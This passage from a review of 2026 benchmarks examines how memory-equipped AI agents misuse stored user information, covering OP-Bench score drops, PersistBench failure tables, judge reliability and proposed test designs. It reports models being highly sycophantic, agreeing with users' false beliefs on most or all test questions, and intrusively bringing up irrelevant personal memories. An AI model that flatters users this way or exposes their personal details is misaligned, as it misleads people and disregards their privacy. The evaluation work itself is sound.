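The researchers tested each model without memory and with four memory systems. The simplest, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), looks up relevant passages from past conversations. The others, Mem0, MemU and MemOS, also condense or organise what they store. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%. For GPT-4o-mini, adding RAG lowered the score from 83.10 to 55.96, a drop of 32.7%.

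| GPT-4o-mini with | LoCoMo answers judged correct | OP-Bench score | Drop on OP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | – | 83.1 | – |
| RAG | 48.7% | 56.0 | 32.7% |
| Mem0 | 6.1% | 46.3 | 44.3% |
| MemU | 56.8% | 40.5 | 51.3% |
| MemOS | 77.9% | 41.9 | 49.6% |

MemOS recalled much more than RAG on LoCoMo, but GPT-4o-mini misused memory more when it had MemOS. A developer who looked only at LoCoMo would choose MemOS without seeing the misuse. Mem0's recall score is so low that it was probably set up incorrectly.

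### How much of the drop is built in

An agent without memory cannot bring up Evan's children, even if its judgement is poor, so all six models scored at least 95 out of 100 on irrelevance without memory. Hu and colleagues treat the score without memory as the upper limit for any fix, but an agent that reached it by forgetting everything would do very badly if Evan asked about something he had told it the week before.

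The way the researchers chose questions also makes the drop larger. Reviewers compared an answer written with memory to one written without it, and kept a question only if the answer with memory was worse. They discarded about 60% of the 4,289 questions they considered. The drop therefore reflects performance on questions known to cause trouble, not how often agents misuse memory in ordinary use. The researchers also prompted the model to act as the user's friend and to use memories, when relevant, to make the reply "personalized and engaging", which may have increased the drop.

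The scoring of false memories is biased against agents with memory. The judge's instructions reward replies in which the agent politely explains that it has no access to earlier conversations. That explanation would be false for an agent with memory, which should instead say, for example, that it has no record of the user studying in Germany. The judge sees only the question and the reply, so it can't check what the agent had stored.

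The results on false factual claims are more convincing, because an agent without memory can also agree with a claim such as "electric cars never cause emissions". GPT-4o-mini's score on these questions fell from 81.0 without memory to between 37.8 and 44.4 with it. Memory, or the friendly prompt that came with it, seems to have made the model much more likely to agree.

The size of the overall drop also depends on how the failures are weighted. No single method reproduces all the published averages from the category scores. If irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy count equally for every model, the drops are still large, ranging from about 32% to 54%.

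Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *PersistBench* by giving models another user's memories. These still contained personal facts that the models could misuse, but none had been chosen to cause a failure on that question. On a sample of 50 sycophancy questions, failure rates fell from 59–100% to 6–42%, so the content of the memories caused most of the failures. The original rates were high partly because the researchers had used a program to search for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail.

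### Why agents overuse memory, and attempts to fix it

The memory systems in OP-Bench retrieved up to five memories for each question and rarely returned none, even when the question had no connection with the user's interests. The model therefore has to ignore the irrelevant ones itself. A filter that admits only memories close in meaning to the question would remove many of these, but it would not solve the problem for baiting questions, because the memories MemU retrieved for them had an average similarity to the question of around 80%.

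Hu and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the prompt contributes as the model writes. In Qwen3-8B, memories received more than twice as much attention as the user's question, even after the researchers adjusted for length. They describe this as memory "hijacking" the reply, though attention alone does not prove that, since a model could attend to a memory and then make little use of it. Removing irrelevant memories before the model replied, one of the fixes they tried, often improved its score, which is consistent with their description.

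One fix gave the model worked examples of separating relevant memories from irrelevant ones. With Mem0, this raised GPT-4o-mini's OP-Bench score from 46.3 to 66.4. With MemOS, however, it reduced the share of correct LoCoMo answers from 77.9% to 69.4%. Hu and colleagues conclude that reducing misuse also reduces useful personalisation.

Their own results leave some doubt. In another fix, called Self-Critic, the model drafted a reply, criticised how the draft used memory, and rewrote it. With RAG, this raised GPT-4o-mini's OP-Bench score from 56.0 to 62.7 and its correct LoCoMo answers from 48.7% to 59.3%. Both scores also rose with the other three memory systems, though the OP-Bench gains were small. Self-Critic added about four seconds to each reply.

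LoCoMo's other measure, F1, gave the opposite result, with a fall from 33.5 to 12.4 with RAG. F1 combines precision, the share of the agent's words that are in the reference answer, with recall, the share of the reference answer's words that the agent gives:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If the reference answer has two words and the agent includes both in a ten-word sentence, precision is 0.2, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.33. Self-Critic may simply have made the answers longer, so whether there was a trade-off depends partly on how researchers score a correct but wordy answer.

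PersistBench shows that filtering a model's memories can reduce their misuse but also prevent nearly all helpful use of them. Pulipaka and colleagues let models see only memories above a similarity threshold. Raising the threshold from 0% to 60% cut the rate at which irrelevant memories affected answers from 50% to 0%, and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%. But failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

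A carefully written prompt did better, with instructions to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's beliefs as facts. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick remained highly sycophantic. Developers may therefore need a different fix for each model.

### Judges, simulated users and ratings

Language models act as judges in most of these tests because human judges are slow and expensive. The scores from OP-Bench's judge, GPT-4o-mini, correlated with human scores at about 0.68. The best judge Hu and colleagues tried reached about 0.74 but cost almost 90 times as much. In PersistBench, a human annotator checked 52 replies for irrelevant memories and agreed with the judge's pass or fail on 79% of them. But the annotator accepted about a third of the replies that the judge had failed.

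Such errors make the exact failure rates doubtful but affect comparisons between models less. When six people compared replies from eight models, they mostly preferred those with the lowest failure rates according to PersistBench's judge. Judges are also more reliable when checking a fact, such as a hotel date, than when deciding whether a remark is intrusive. Even on factual questions, a judge can make the same mistakes as the agent. This is a risk in *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), where Claude Opus 4.5 built the memories, wrote some of the answers and judged all of them.

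Simulated users such as Evan cause a different problem, because OP-Bench's reviewers had to imagine how a user would react. Some real parents might like an agent to ask about their children. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* (2026) describes a benchmark, PERMA, that adds noise to conversations to imitate erratic users, but the noise cannot show what people find helpful or intrusive. Invented users who state their identity can also produce far stronger effects than real accounts do, as the study of film recommendations showed.

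OP-Bench asks each question on its own, so it doesn't measure repetition, although users may tire of an agent that keeps mentioning their dog. Pulipaka and colleagues placed 150 of their questions at the end of conversations with a simulated user, each three to five turns long. Sycophancy and the use of irrelevant memories remained about as common as when the questions were asked alone. But when earlier turns led up to the question, the rate at which GPT-5.2 failed to use a helpful memory rose from 26% to 46%. Testing with single questions can therefore overestimate how well an agent uses memory in conversation.

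Asking real users how satisfied they are would avoid having to imagine their reactions, but it would reward flattery. The people who compared replies for PersistBench preferred less sycophantic models, but the replies addressed other people's beliefs. Users may still reward agreement with their own beliefs, so a test of financial advice needs someone other than the user to check the advice.

### Tests that score both use and restraint

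Several benchmarks from 2026 penalise an agent both for misusing memory and for ignoring it. BASIS-Bench does something similar for demographic traits by testing for unwanted stereotyping and requested adaptation. PersistBench has 200 questions on which irrelevant memories should not affect the answer, 200 on which the user's beliefs should not, and 100 on which memory should help. These are the failure rates of four of its 18 models:

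| Model | Did not fully use helpful memories | Used irrelevant memories | Was sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 18% | 87.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4% | 59.5% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 4% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 13% | 88% |

Gemini 3 Pro used helpful memories almost perfectly but was sycophantic on every question designed to test for it. GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint of all 18 models but often missed memories that would have helped. The two sets of scores are not strictly comparable, because a model failed a restraint question if it got any of three attempts wrong, but had only one attempt at each question about helpful memories. On a single attempt, GPT-5.2 was sycophantic 36% of the time.

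*MemSyco-Bench* (2026) uses a more careful rule, under which its judge counts mentioning a preference as misuse only if the preference controls a part of the decision where it doesn't belong. The judge's instructions also describe discarding a still-useful preference as a failure. By this standard, an agent could mention the 72-year-old's granddaughter when discussing investments, but could not recommend a fund just because she likes its name.

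The broadest of these tests is *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Meta and two American universities. They started with more than a million records of what people liked, watched or skipped on social media. To protect privacy, the records combined the histories of about ten similar people at a time. GPT-5.5 then turned them into 200 invented users with names, chats and calendars. Some tasks reward using this information, while others require restraint, such as recommending a hotel without mentioning the user's interest in facial surgery.

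The best set-up, Claude Opus 4.8 with tools for searching the user's files, scored 53.7% overall. The researchers also compared giving a model the user's full history with giving it a short written summary. On three tests of restraint, the summary lowered GPT-5.5's score from 75.4% to 71.0% but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's from 57.0% to 69.9%. Both versions contained information about the user, so this comparison avoids the main flaw in OP-Bench's comparison. It also suggests that a memory system's effect depends on the model using it.

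An agent can also correctly recall a fact that is no longer useful, such as a user's interest in planning a cruise they have already taken. GPT-5.5 with Mem0 still relied on expired short-term interests 51.4% of the time, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5 with a written summary.

PersonaMem-v3 still has some of the older tests' weaknesses. Its users are partly invented, and models judge many of the replies. When an agent ranks posts for a user's feed, the right answer is the post the user later engaged with. Like LaMP, this task rewards predicting behaviour, and people often click on things they later regret clicking.

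A better test would give the agent two questions for each stored fact, one that needs the fact and one that doesn't, and award a point only if the agent handled both correctly. An agent that always used its memory, or never used it, would get half the questions right but none of the pairs. An agent that handled 80% of each kind correctly would get about 64% of the pairs right if its mistakes were independent.

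The test should also involve real people using their own accounts for several weeks, with memory turned on for a random half of them. Experts could check the accuracy of the answers without knowing which half they came from, while the users judged whether the answers were helpful or intrusive. To protect their privacy, users could approve each memory before the agent stored it, as *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) proposes for memory systems in general. Ordinary chatbots' memory works less like this, so the researchers would need to compare the agent with one that stores memories automatically.
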